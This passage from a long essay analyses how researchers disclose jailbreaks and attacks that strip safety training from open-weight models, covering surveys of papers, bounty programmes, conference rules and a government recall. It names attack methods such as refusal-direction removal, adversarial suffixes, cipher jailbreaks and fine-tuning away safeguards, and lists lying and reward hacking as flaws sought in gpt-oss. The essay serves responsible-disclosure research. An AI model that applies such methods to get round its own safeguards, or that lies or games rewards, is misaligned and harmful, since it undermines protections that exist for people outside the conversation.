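which is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. With the essay's doubling time of 4.3 months and a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months. The essay offers no direct evidence that attackers behave this way, though it considers stockpiling reasonably likely among well-funded groups.

The model applies to hosted services, where using a jailbreak exposes it to the operator. An attacker with a private copy of the weights can use a jailbreak without revealing it and still save it for a hosted model later. When someone later publishes the technique, the problem might appear to have started then, even though it already existed.

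### What it would take to blame the refusal paper

The sequence from the 2024 finding to abliteration, the automated tool and the forum recommendation is easy to follow, but holding the paper responsible for harm requires knowing what would have happened without it.

Suppose that 100 serious crimes over three years involved abliterated models, and that 80 of the offenders would otherwise have used a model stripped by retraining. The method made a difference in the other 20. Suppose that 2 of these occurred in the first year, 6 in the second and 12 in the third, as the method caught on. If another group would have published the same finding a year later, and its effects had also been delayed by a year, the method would have made a difference in 8 crimes by now instead of 20. The paper would then account for 12 of the 100.

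Nobody has real figures for any of these steps. People could certainly have used other methods instead, since they were already stripping models cheaply and in large numbers by 2023. But ease also matters. Research by Hunter's centre found that abliterated models now outnumber those stripped by all other methods on the main repository, and the number of producers rose sharply once the tool came out. Some of the new producers might never have learned to retrain a model.

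No one knows how soon someone else would have made the discovery. We also don't know how many crimes depended on abliterated models, because the public reports contain claims and recommendations but no case in which investigators showed that an offender depended on one.

The tool also makes it harder to assign blame. Its developer released it about 17 months after the paper, and it removed most of the skill that the method had required. As with BadUSB, publishing the finding without the code might have changed little, since other people wrote their own code. The finding also helped defenders by giving them a test that needed few resources and exposed weaknesses in the safeguards TAR and SEAM.

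## Surveys and examples of what researchers disclose

Researchers who publish attacks on language models often don't explain how they decided what to release. To measure this, Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and recorded whether the authors discussed ethics, warned a developer or shared working code.

### A survey of 80 security papers

Lent and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of conference papers on language processing, for "security" together with terms for particular kinds of attack, such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They left out "attack" and "defense", which might have skewed the results. Their sample has 80 papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. To check its coverage, they traced citations from 11 widely cited papers and found about 200 security papers at the field's main venues.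 The sample includes 70 of these, or roughly a third.

They then coded each paper by hand. To find a discussion of ethics, they looked for a dedicated section, checked other likely places, and finally searched the whole text for "ethic". They looked for coordinated disclosure in a similar way, with search terms such as "disclose" and "contact". They also followed links to code and counted a broken link or an empty repository as no usable code.

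Lent and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers. Authors raised the possibility of misuse in 37 percent, and none reported coordinated disclosure. Another 36 percent of the papers came without usable code. This is little reassurance about misuse, because a dead link is not a deliberate precaution, and Lent and colleagues think missing code slows defenders more than attackers.

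Authors also disagreed about whether their work was risky. Those who studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model, mentioned misuse most often. Some researchers who developed defences wrote that nobody could misuse their work, while another group warned that attackers might study its defence to get around it.

The choice of models partly excuses the absence of any reported disclosure. Many of the papers attacked BERT and RoBERTa, which were several years old, or small language models that the researchers had trained themselves. Researchers don't need to warn a company about a model that only they have. Lent and colleagues reply that Google and Meta still distribute official versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which remain in heavy use, and that authors who attacked newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure either.

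Some authors may have notified a company without mentioning it in the paper, and the search could have missed a sentence such as "we reported this to the vendor" in an appendix. Lent and colleagues point to a 2024 paper outside the sample by Carlini and colleagues, who told OpenAI about a flaw and published only after the company had responded to it.

The survey also provides only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. "Jailbreak" wasn't a search term, and the sample leaves out preprints, including the best-known jailbreak paper of 2023. Lent and colleagues fear that ethical practice is worse outside peer-reviewed venues, but they didn't test this.

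### Why disclosure for open weights is an open problem

Coordinated disclosure assumes that some organisation maintains the product. People can still download an open-weight model long after its developer has stopped working on it, and then it's unclear whom researchers should tell or what that person could do. Lent and colleagues compare this with a thought experiment about an implanted medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Nobody can repair the device, so researchers who find a flaw have to choose between respecting patients' right to know and protecting their peace of mind.

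Lent and colleagues don't offer a general rule for language models. They consider the dilemma less acute than for a patient with an implant, because most users can replace a flawed model fairly easily, but they make an exception for critical sectors such as healthcare. They also point out that language researchers are expected to test their methods on more and more models, while each disclosure requires personal correspondence that nobody can automate. A team that attacks twenty models may have to contact twenty developers, and perhaps also the companies that have built products on those models.

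Lent and colleagues advise researchers to give 60 to 90 days' notice where coordination is possible, and to state in the paper that they did. For open-weight models, they ask researchers to try their best to alert the developer or hosting platform. Large companies usually have a channel for bug reports. For a smaller developer, they suggest opening an issue on GitHub or Hugging Face, or emailing the researchers who introduced the model in a paper. They say researchers should then decide whether to publish and explain their reasoning. Researchers who think their code is too dangerous to release should consider whether to publish at all.

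This advice is reasonable but needs some care with jailbreaks, because describing a technique in an issue on a public repository publishes it. Posting a request for a private contact would be safer. The last recommendation also seems too strict if it discourages papers without code. Maple and colleagues gave companies useful information about which models resist jailbreaks while keeping the attacks private.

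### Bypassed safeguards in research on AI hacking

Some researchers use a jailbreak as a step towards another goal. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) surveyed papers that present AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. An agent like this is useless if its model refuses to hack. The current version covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, 35 found through a database search and 19 by tracing citations of two early papers.

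Happe scored the papers on eleven points, based on a 2012 statement of research ethics called the Menlo Report and on the 2026 rules of security conferences. Two AI models also scored the papers, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

Fifty-seven percent of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15 percent reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91 percent described precautions that protected the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. Happe and Cito conclude that safeguards in this field commonly protect the experiment rather than the public.

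In nine of the papers (17 percent), the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's provider. Another three teams chose a model because it had weaker safeguards. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see a bypass as a routine by-product that isn't worth reporting.

| What the authors did with their code | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released it publicly | 21 | 39% |
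| Printed the attack prompts but did not release the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or restricted it for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention whether it was available | 23 | 43% |

The gap between 57 and 15 percent depends on what counts as a countermeasure. Counting general security advice as one raises the 15 percent to 33. Happe and Cito also calculate a generous upper limit of 70 percent, which assumes that everyone who didn't mention their code deliberately kept it private. As in the survey by Lent and colleagues, the scores reflect only what authors wrote down.

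In Happe and Cito's data, discussions of ethics were about one and a half times as common in the papers that the database had missed, which were preprints, as in the papers it had found. With so few papers, the difference could be chance, but the data don't support the fear that preprints are worse.

Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would make the authors' own tool more dangerous. This is a serious omission for anyone publishing an attack on open weights, because Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that an old removal method can do more harm on a newer model.

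### What individual authors released

Authors who explain their decisions differ widely in what they choose to publish. The examples here all come from papers that include some statement about disclosure or release, so their authors are probably more careful than average.

Some researchers have released nearly everything. In 2023, Zou and colleagues described adversarial suffixes, strings of text that can make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They published their code after telling the companies that hosted the closed models they had attacked, and argued that any dedicated team could have found the technique. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, gives similar reasons for the public collection of attacks in JailbreakBench, arguing that most attack code is already public, that search engines can find the information the jailbreaks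 extract, and that developers can train models on the collected prompts. The JailbreakBench team also shared its material with leading AI companies before releasing it.

Arditi and colleagues published their 2024 finding about refusals in full, with code. They acknowledged that their method made it slightly easier to remove refusals from open models. But people could already do this by retraining, so they didn't think the method substantially changed the risk of releasing weights.

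In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 and described the work in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They kept the altered weights within their research group to limit direct misuse, and withheld their dataset and exact methods to make the work harder to copy. They disclosed the basic concept, the cost and the results, which they thought were enough to convince people that safety training doesn't survive the release of a model's weights.

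One reader of the online version objected to publishing the weakness, having found it too but kept quiet in the belief that it was wrong to publicise a safety problem without a solution. Another wanted more released and asked for the team's set of harmful test questions, arguing that safety researchers needed a better benchmark than the public one. The restriction on the weights may have been looser in practice than stated, since someone who appears to be one of the authors offered a reader access in the comments for research into how the model worked.

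Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, reversed this arrangement. They studied a stripped version of GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model. The altered weights were already public, but the researchers withheld the code that had produced them. They reasoned that the weights are only one model, whereas people could use the code on many others.

This distinction makes sense for protecting other models, but it doesn't protect GLM-5.3-Flash, because anyone can download a stripped copy. OrcaRouter, the company behind the research, had publicly posted the weights under its own account. The paper also contains everything a skilled engineer needs to rebuild the code. Shi and colleagues admit that these details could help attackers and that withholding the code makes their results harder to check. They argue that defenders gain more, because defenders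 need the same details to audit a model.

Other recent papers restrict only the material that someone could misuse directly. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a backdoor attack and releases its training and detection methods, but the altered models are available only for research, with each request subject to approval. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes with code and small models the researchers trained, but not the models' answers to harmful prompts. *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026), which builds on the 2023 suffix attack, proposes a research-only release without harmful datasets or ready-made scripts. That may keep a faster version from casual users, but they can still download the 2023 original.

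### Withheld prompts and released tools

Researchers often withhold prompts as a compromise, but other materials they release can undo the protection. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three hosted models with an AI attacker that tries to jailbreak them over several turns. He withheld the successful prompts because their exact wording could help attackers, but he lists the attacker model among the released materials. It is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, retrained so that it wouldn't refuse to write attacks. Anyone who obtains it can generate new prompts, and it is also an open-weight model stripped of safeguards.

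Owiredu-Ashley told none of the affected companies because he considered the general techniques already well known. This seems somewhat inconsistent with his reason for withholding the prompts. If the exact wording is useful enough to attackers to justify withholding it, it would probably also help companies block the prompts.

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, was more consistent. He published his test procedure, his scoring rules, and prompts without their riskiest details. He put the full transcripts in a restricted archive for peer reviewers and affected companies. He also offered a cryptographic commitment, which lets them check that everyone received the same unaltered files. Verdult and colleagues had used a similar technique to prove when they wrote their paper on car keys.

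Schwarz tested four models, including Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft that he ran on his own machine. His disclosure policy treats it the same as the hosted models, although Microsoft can't fix the copies people have downloaded.

Schwarz and Owiredu-Ashley work independently, so each has to judge requests for restricted material without the expert committee or legal agreements that protect the data on AI-designed proteins. If they stop answering email, researchers may lose access to the material.

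### What happened to the reports

Reporting an attack privately can still work well when the company that receives the report hosts the model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes an attack that was disclosed to the affected companies in full technical detail before publication. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the attack then stopped working. According to the paper, someone had reported the underlying weakness that May, but the providers had not accepted that it had security implications. The fuller demonstration may have changed their minds, though the timing alone can't prove it.

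Other reports go unanswered. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) published a log of his attempts to report a jailbreak that hides requests in a cipher.

| Company | How he reported it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Emailed its user-safety address in April and again on May 20, then wrote to individual researchers | No meaningful reply from the safety address; one researcher answered and promised to pass the report on |
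| OpenAI | Submitted a form on May 20 | Replied within days, asked for details and passed them to the relevant teams |
| Google | Used the reporting tool in Gemini twice on May 20 | None |

Rivasseau withheld his code until the companies had dealt with the problem. In June, Anthropic released a model that no longer allowed a setting his attack relied on. He hopes his report contributed to this but can't tell. His log covers one person's experience with one jailbreak, so it can't establish how often companies ignore reports. But it shows that a paper may lack a company response even when its author was diligent, which is another reason to be careful with the zero in the survey by Lent and colleagues.

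Researchers also differ on whether to wait for companies to respond before publishing. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reported its findings to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21. It provided a database of attack templates, although the disclosure process was still under way when the paper was submitted. *REPRO* (2026) released code for generating jailbreaks and promised to send the attacks it had found to any affected company that asked, which leaves it to the company to notice the paper. The researchers plan to give advance notice if they find new kinds of attack, and describe their current policy as "an ongoing judgment rather than a settled one".

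### "Attackers already know this"

The most common argument for publishing is that the attack isn't new. For models with released weights, this is a good argument if an established method already works on them, as retraining did when Arditi and colleagues published their attack.

Publishing a method doesn't make it usable by everyone. Arditi and colleagues expected their method to make it only slightly easier to remove a model's refusals, but the number of people producing models without refusals rose sharply once others had automated the method.

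A familiar method can also fail on a new kind of model. Shi and colleagues defend their paper partly on the grounds that the attack is already public. But they found that the usual version achieved less than a tenth of the possible reduction in refusals on GLM-5.3-Flash. They also explain how to close the gap, which would be new information to an attacker who knew only the usual version.

JailbreakBench makes the related argument that search engines already provide the same information. This has become less convincing, since models in the Tech Against Terrorism tests sometimes gave real help beyond an ordinary search. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that carries out a cyberattack itself, which a search engine can't do.

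### "Someone else would find it"

Lermen and colleagues' work on Llama 2 provides unusually good evidence of rediscovery. Yang and colleagues had removed safeguards from smaller models by retraining them on only a hundred harmful examples, and the two teams worked in parallel without knowing about each other. At least two readers commented that they had also found how easily retraining removes safeguards. The basic finding would have become public even if Lermen and colleagues had said nothing.

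Few techniques have such a clear record of independent discovery. Authors usually have to guess how easily others could repeat their work, and a solution can seem obvious to someone who has already found it. Several research groups reached the same result at once, but criminals might not have reached it as quickly, especially if none of the groups had published.

Even when others are likely to rediscover a technique, publishing it still has to benefit somebody. *What the Model Cannot See* makes a better case for that benefit than most papers. It says that the attack takes little more than one idea, while reliable detection depends on details that are easy to get wrong. Publishing both should therefore help defenders more than attackers. A paper on removing safeguards from an ordinary open-weight model rarely has a comparable benefit.

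When researchers consider an altered model too dangerous to release, the possibility that others could rebuild it doesn't fully justify releasing it, because a finished model also helps people who couldn't. The case for release is stronger for the models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They are small, with at most a billion parameters, and anyone with enough computing power could train similar ones from public materials.

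### "Developers need to know"

A private report is often enough to warn a model's developer. But companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and a researcher who finds a flaw usually can't identify all of these companies. A public warning can reach the ones the researcher doesn't know about.

People who deploy open-weight models can choose another model or add a filter once they know which models are affected and what kind of jailbreak works, so they don't need the whole attack. The finder can share examples privately with those who train their own filters. The need to warn deployers is therefore a good reason to publish a finding but a weak reason to publish code.

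An unanswered report strengthens the case for a public warning, because the finder has no assurance that anyone will act. Even then, a paper with limited detail can put pressure on a company without giving attackers a finished tool. Rivasseau described his method and results but withheld the code.

Publicity may not change anything either. Lermen and colleagues wrote their paper partly to persuade Meta to reconsider releasing its powerful models, but Meta kept releasing Llama weights. Publishing more detailed instructions or code for removing Llama 2's safety training probably wouldn't have made a difference. Meta's engineers could easily have retrained the model themselves to check the paper's claim, and the disagreement was over whether the benefits of open release outweighed the risk.

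## Rules of conferences, developers and reporting bodies

A conference can reject a paper because its authors never warned the affected company, and a developer can make secrecy a condition of paying for a report. Most of these rules suit software or hosted AI services, where someone can fix a flaw. A researcher who finds a new way to remove an open-weight model's safeguards has to work out what the rules require when nobody can fix the flaw.

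### What four conferences require

USENIX and IEEE each run a leading security conference that expects authors to report the flaws they find. USENIX has changed its rules for 2027. Among the largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (2026) has a short rule on disclosure, while ICML's *Research Ethics* has none.

| Conference | Whom authors should tell, and when | Whether authors may keep code private |
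|---|---|---|
| USENIX 2026 | The responsible company or a coordinating body, on discovery, unless the authors can justify a delay | Yes, if reviewers accept the reason |
| USENIX 2027 | No explicit rule; the preliminary call refers authors to the 2026 guidelines | Yes, for reasons that include "adversarial risk" |
| IEEE 2026 | Vendors and other stakeholders, by the deadline for replying to reviewers | Yes; IEEE encourages sharing but doesn't require it |
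| NeurIPS 2026 | The system's owner, by following the owner's procedure | Yes, if readers have enough information to reproduce the results |
| ICML 2026 | No rule in its ethics guidelines | No rule in its ethics guidelines |

### Reporting a flaw that nobody can fix

USENIX wants researchers to report a flaw promptly because attackers may find it independently and the people responsible need time to respond. Both reasons apply to a jailbreak prompt that works on products built on an open-weight model. They apply less well to safeguard removal, because a few weeks' advance notice makes little difference to the developer's next model.

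USENIX may reject a paper submitted to its 2026 symposium if the authors haven't yet reported the flaw and don't give a convincing ethical argument for the delay. They could argue that nobody can fix the copies of the model that people already have. This is a poor reason not to report the flaw at all, because a private message to the developer takes almost no effort and doesn't help attackers, but it is a better reason to publish soon after reporting.

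USENIX suggests reporting widespread flaws through an organisation that coordinates disclosure, such as CISA. For a popular open-weight model, this makes more sense than writing only to its developer, who may not know which companies use it. IEEE's phrase "other stakeholders" is broad enough to include hosting services, model repositories and deployers.

IEEE lets authors report flaws later than USENIX does. In the second submission cycle for 2026, authors submitted papers by November 13, 2025, and replied to reviewers by February 17. Final versions of accepted papers were due on April 17, for immediate publication. A company that heard about a flaw on February 17, the last permitted day, might have had only 59 days before the paper came out, slightly less than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend. This could be too short for a deployer who has to replace a model, though IEEE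 strongly recommends that authors report earlier.

IEEE asks researchers to avoid gratuitous harm to "affected users" and to protect them where possible. But users are the wrong group to worry about when a model has been stripped of its safeguards, because they want the safeguards gone and the likely victim is someone who has never used the model. An author who took the wording literally might conclude that nobody needs protecting.

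USENIX's ethics guidelines for 2026 require authors to consider everyone the work might affect, including society at large, and to justify the decision to publish separately from the decision to do the research. The separate justification matters for open-weight models because the experiments are easy to defend. A researcher who tests a private copy doesn't put a live service or its customers at risk, so nearly all of the possible harm comes from publication. Happe and Cito found that researchers who published papers on AI hacking commonly took precautions with their experiments but seldom reported any that protected the public.

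The guidelines also warn authors against relying on precedent, since new technology can make a once acceptable procedure unacceptable. Researchers who publish removal methods often point out that others have already released similar code. But code published in 2024 helped people remove safeguards from that year's models, and the same code may now work on a far more capable model.

USENIX accepts that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. However, researchers who make that choice get no paper or credit, and their careers depend on publishing. The rule therefore probably works better as a reason for reviewers to reject a paper than for authors not to submit one.

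### Whose procedure to follow

NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners", and the same sentence appears in the standing NeurIPS Code of Ethics. The owner of a hosted model is obvious, but the owner of an open-weight model could be the developer, a company that hosts a copy or anyone who has downloaded one.

Even if the developer counts as the owner, its procedure may not help. Some developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, and others accept them only from people who agree to keep them secret. An author who obeyed the NeurIPS rule strictly could have no procedure to follow, or could follow one and be left without permission to publish.

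Reviewers can flag a paper for NeurIPS's ethics committee. The committee can only advise, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication status after publication and inform the authors' institutions. These penalties may deter people, but readers will still know the technique. If people can use it on weights they already have, only a review before publication can prevent the harm, yet NeurIPS, USENIX and IEEE all let authors post a paper online before reviewers see it.

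ICML sorts ethical concerns into six categories, and a jailbreak doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The example under privacy and security is personal data. The legal compliance category focuses on copyright and on practices that the EU AI Act bans, such as rating people by their social behaviour. Authors still have to make a reasonable effort to identify risks, and ICML refers them to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion. A conscientious author might find the disclosure rule there, but a reviewer who notices that nobody warned the developer has no obvious category to report this under.

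### Keeping code private

For 2026, USENIX requires authors to provide their artefacts when they submit a paper, unless they can explain why not. One acceptable reason is to stop attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed". Defenses may never be deployed on private copies of a model. Authors could conclude that they may withhold the code forever, or that they have nothing to wait for and should release it now. This reason is only an example, so authors can also argue directly that the risk is permanent.

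Reviewers then decide whether the argument is good enough. Under USENIX's separate rules for artefacts, authors who fail to convince them must share the material, or the paper won't be published. Authors who release everything have to discuss the risks in their ethics appendix but don't need special permission, so the burden of proof falls mostly on authors who want to withhold material.

This is the right approach for most research. Qi and colleagues could show that two safeguards were weaker than claimed because the developers had released their code. The approach is less suitable for the first working attack on a powerful, tamper-resistant model, because if a reviewer wrongly insists on publication, nobody can undo it.

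As a compromise, USENIX lets authors put sensitive artefacts in a permanent archive such as Zenodo and approve each request for access, as long as they release the harmless parts. This form of tiered access costs very little, but authors have to vet the applicants themselves.

In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX makes the ethics appendix optional but still strongly encourages authors to include one. The organisers expect most papers to need little ethical analysis and want to concentrate on those with new or substantial risks. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds or ask for more information. But the call omits the 2026 requirement to report a flaw promptly or justify the delay, and USENIX now refers authors to the earlier guidelines mainly for examples and resources. Conscientious authors will probably behave as before, so the change matters more for those who would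 not have thought about disclosure unless they had to write a page on it.

The 2027 rules on code are a better fit for released weights. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for keeping artefacts private, and this no longer depends on whether defences have been deployed. Where possible, authors still give reviewers the material in confidence and state which parts will stay private. These few independent reviewers can then check the work without anyone publishing an attack tool, although other researchers will have to trust them.

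NeurIPS asks researchers who release a model with a high risk of misuse to include safeguards that allow for "controlled use", such as making users accept a code of conduct. This rule applies directly to altered weights. Researchers would seem to break it by letting anyone download a powerful model whose safety training has been removed, but not by giving that model to approved researchers under an agreement. A written description may be enough to let everyone else reproduce the work.

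### Which jailbreaks developers accept

A developer may not want authors to report jailbreaks to it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They are campaigning for a better system, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages largely support their description.

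| Programme | What it accepts | Secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Misuse of AI agents and other safety flaws, but not jailbreaks | Not a channel for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety test on its latest hosted models | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's general bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure; jailbreaks go to a separate email address | Researchers wait for written confirmation before disclosing a flaw |
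| Anthropic's weapons programme | Jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | No non-disclosure agreement; researchers coordinate timing with Anthropic |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Ordinary security flaws, where a programme exists, but not jailbreaks | Not a channel for jailbreaks |

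OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty in March and may make exceptions to pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A new way to strip the safeguards from gpt-oss would almost certainly fail this test, however dangerous it was, because OpenAI can't fix copies of the model on other people's computers. The condition is sensible for a company that wants reports it can act on, but it excludes the flaws that are hardest to fix.

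OpenAI's biology bounty is narrower still. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the round that opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make the model answer five biosafety questions without triggering its moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, doubled the reward and shifted the focus to GPT-5.6. The programme doesn't cover OpenAI's open-weight models.

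Google argues that fixing jailbreaks requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of attacks. Peng and colleagues' work on rapid response supports that reply for hosted models. For released weights, Google has the better argument, because it can change only the next model. But feedback buttons are the wrong channel for reporting jailbreaks of released weights, because someone who runs Google's open-weight model Gemma on their own computer doesn't have them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that the buttons don't let users describe a method.

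A dedicated reporting address doesn't guarantee an answer either. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, provides an email address for concerns about its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also claim that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. This slightly overstates the problem, because Anthropic's May 2026 policy gives a separate email address for jailbreaks. But these researchers could easily miss the address, since it appears in the rules of a programme that excludes them. When Rivasseau reported his cipher attack that month, he wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address and got no meaningful reply, though the jailbreak address might have worked better.

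It's also unclear whether people who report jailbreaks have legal protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its bounty policy, but the programme covers code and infrastructure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that such promises don't clearly extend to jailbreaks, and that testing a hosted model for harmful answers breaks its terms of use. This is less of a problem with open weights because the researcher doesn't need an account that the developer can close, though the model's licence may still impose conditions.

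Barton-Cooper and Gleave's examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their criticism therefore isn't evidence about Mistral, NVIDIA or the Chinese companies that publish many of the leading open-weight models.

### Secrecy agreements and other people's models

A company has a good reason to ask for silence while it fixes a hosted model, but confidentiality agreements can last much longer. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In software security, an embargo normally ends after a few months, and researchers can usually warn other affected companies in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that permanent secrecy protects the companies' reputations more than it protects the public.

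The stricter terms are partly defensible. Instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after the company has blocked the prompt that produced them, so researchers should keep the model's answers private indefinitely. But this doesn't justify hiding how often jailbreaks succeed or how long companies take to fix them.

Secrecy causes a particular problem when a jailbreak works on both hosted and open-weight models. Suppose a researcher develops a prompt on an open-weight model, finds that it also works on a hosted one and submits it to the hosted model's bounty programme. The company adds a filter and pays the reward, but banks and hospitals that use the open-weight model remain exposed, and the researcher may have promised not to tell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether participants can share such a finding with other developers. Researchers should settle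 this before signing, because the deployers may have no other source of warning.

Anthropic's newer cyber programme shows that a company can run a programme without these terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, though they aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of pressure from the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5. That is plausible, but the lasting danger of biological instructions could also explain some of the difference.

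Fear of lawsuits may make companies reluctant to accept reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's own records of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The problem would be worse for an open-weight developer, which would have a written record of a danger it could not remove, whereas a company that hosts its model can show that it received a report and fixed the flaw. However, nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits explains any particular unanswered report, and an understaffed safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

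### OpenAI's challenge for gpt-oss

By contrast, when OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reports that participants could submit up to five issues, each with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The topics ranged from lying to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how people score its work.

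An event listing, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, says that entrants had to describe their strategy and tools in a write-up on Kaggle, a data science competition website, and upload their findings there as datasets. One aim was to help the open-source community build better safety tools. Sharing the findings makes sense for a model that anyone can run, because many of the people who could use them work outside OpenAI.

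The challenge also carried some risk. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that OpenAI wanted "novel" vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before. Those are the ones attackers are least likely to know already. But OpenAI had reason to think the stakes were low, because it had concluded that even versions of the larger model it deliberately retrained to be dangerous did not reach its threshold for high capability.

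OpenAI was more careful with those retrained models. In the model card, it describes how it made them and what it found, but says it is not releasing them. Lermen and colleagues also published their results on Llama 2 without releasing the altered weights.

The competition was also short. According to Hackaday's *OpenAI Releases Gpt-oss AI Model, Offers Bounty For Vulnerabilities* (2025), entries closed on August 26, three weeks after the release, but people can keep finding flaws in gpt-oss for as long as anyone uses it. OpenAI's model card leaves other companies to decide how to keep their own systems safe. Reporting a flaw to OpenAI after the deadline might improve its next model, but those companies would need to hear about the flaw too.

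### Bodies that pass reports on

A researcher can reach more developers through an intermediary. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure among software vendors since 1988, and no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it but point out that it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

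This route could help warn deployers about a prompt jailbreak, because a coordinator has more contacts and authority than a single researcher. It still wouldn't reach everyone, and McDaniel and colleagues found that coordination works less well when many vendors are involved. For safeguard removal, CERT/CC could pass on a warning, but the advisory it usually issues as a last step, telling users how to fix the flaw, would be of little use.

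Companies also share information about jailbreaks and defences under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Members can therefore learn of a jailbreak from each other without publication, which weakens the argument that only a public paper will warn them. But it's unclear how much they share, and a small business that runs an open-weight model can't rely on an agreement it isn't part of.

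The US government is also starting to receive reports of jailbreaks. An executive order of June 2, 2026, called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury. Anthropic has promised to take part and to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. Officials may therefore learn of flaws that researchers report to a company, which can have major consequences, as the case of Claude Fable 5 shows.

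### A model that the government could withdraw

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In response, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model, wherever they lived. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small group of vetted defenders. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

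*Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls this the first government recall of a deployed frontier cyber model. It quotes Anthropic's objection that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be cause for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process. *Policy Pulse* notes that the government had published no technical threshold for such a recall and that outsiders could see no way to appeal.

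Anthropic's tests support its objection. Every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but officials later lifted the controls.

The government's approach would be hard to apply to Kimi, because Moonshot generally releases its models' weights and an American export order can't remove a model from computers in other countries. If officials had learned of a similar jailbreak for a downloaded model, they might have persuaded American repositories and hosting services to withdraw it, but that would not have affected people who already had copies. In this case, the government withdrew a protected model while people could get the same help from other models, some of them weaker.

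The recall also hurt defenders, because the vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities lost access. Only some American ones had it back by the end of June. A company that expects a minor finding to shut down its main product might become less willing to invite reports. Anthropic has so far done the opposite, opening its cyber programme and creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

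### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

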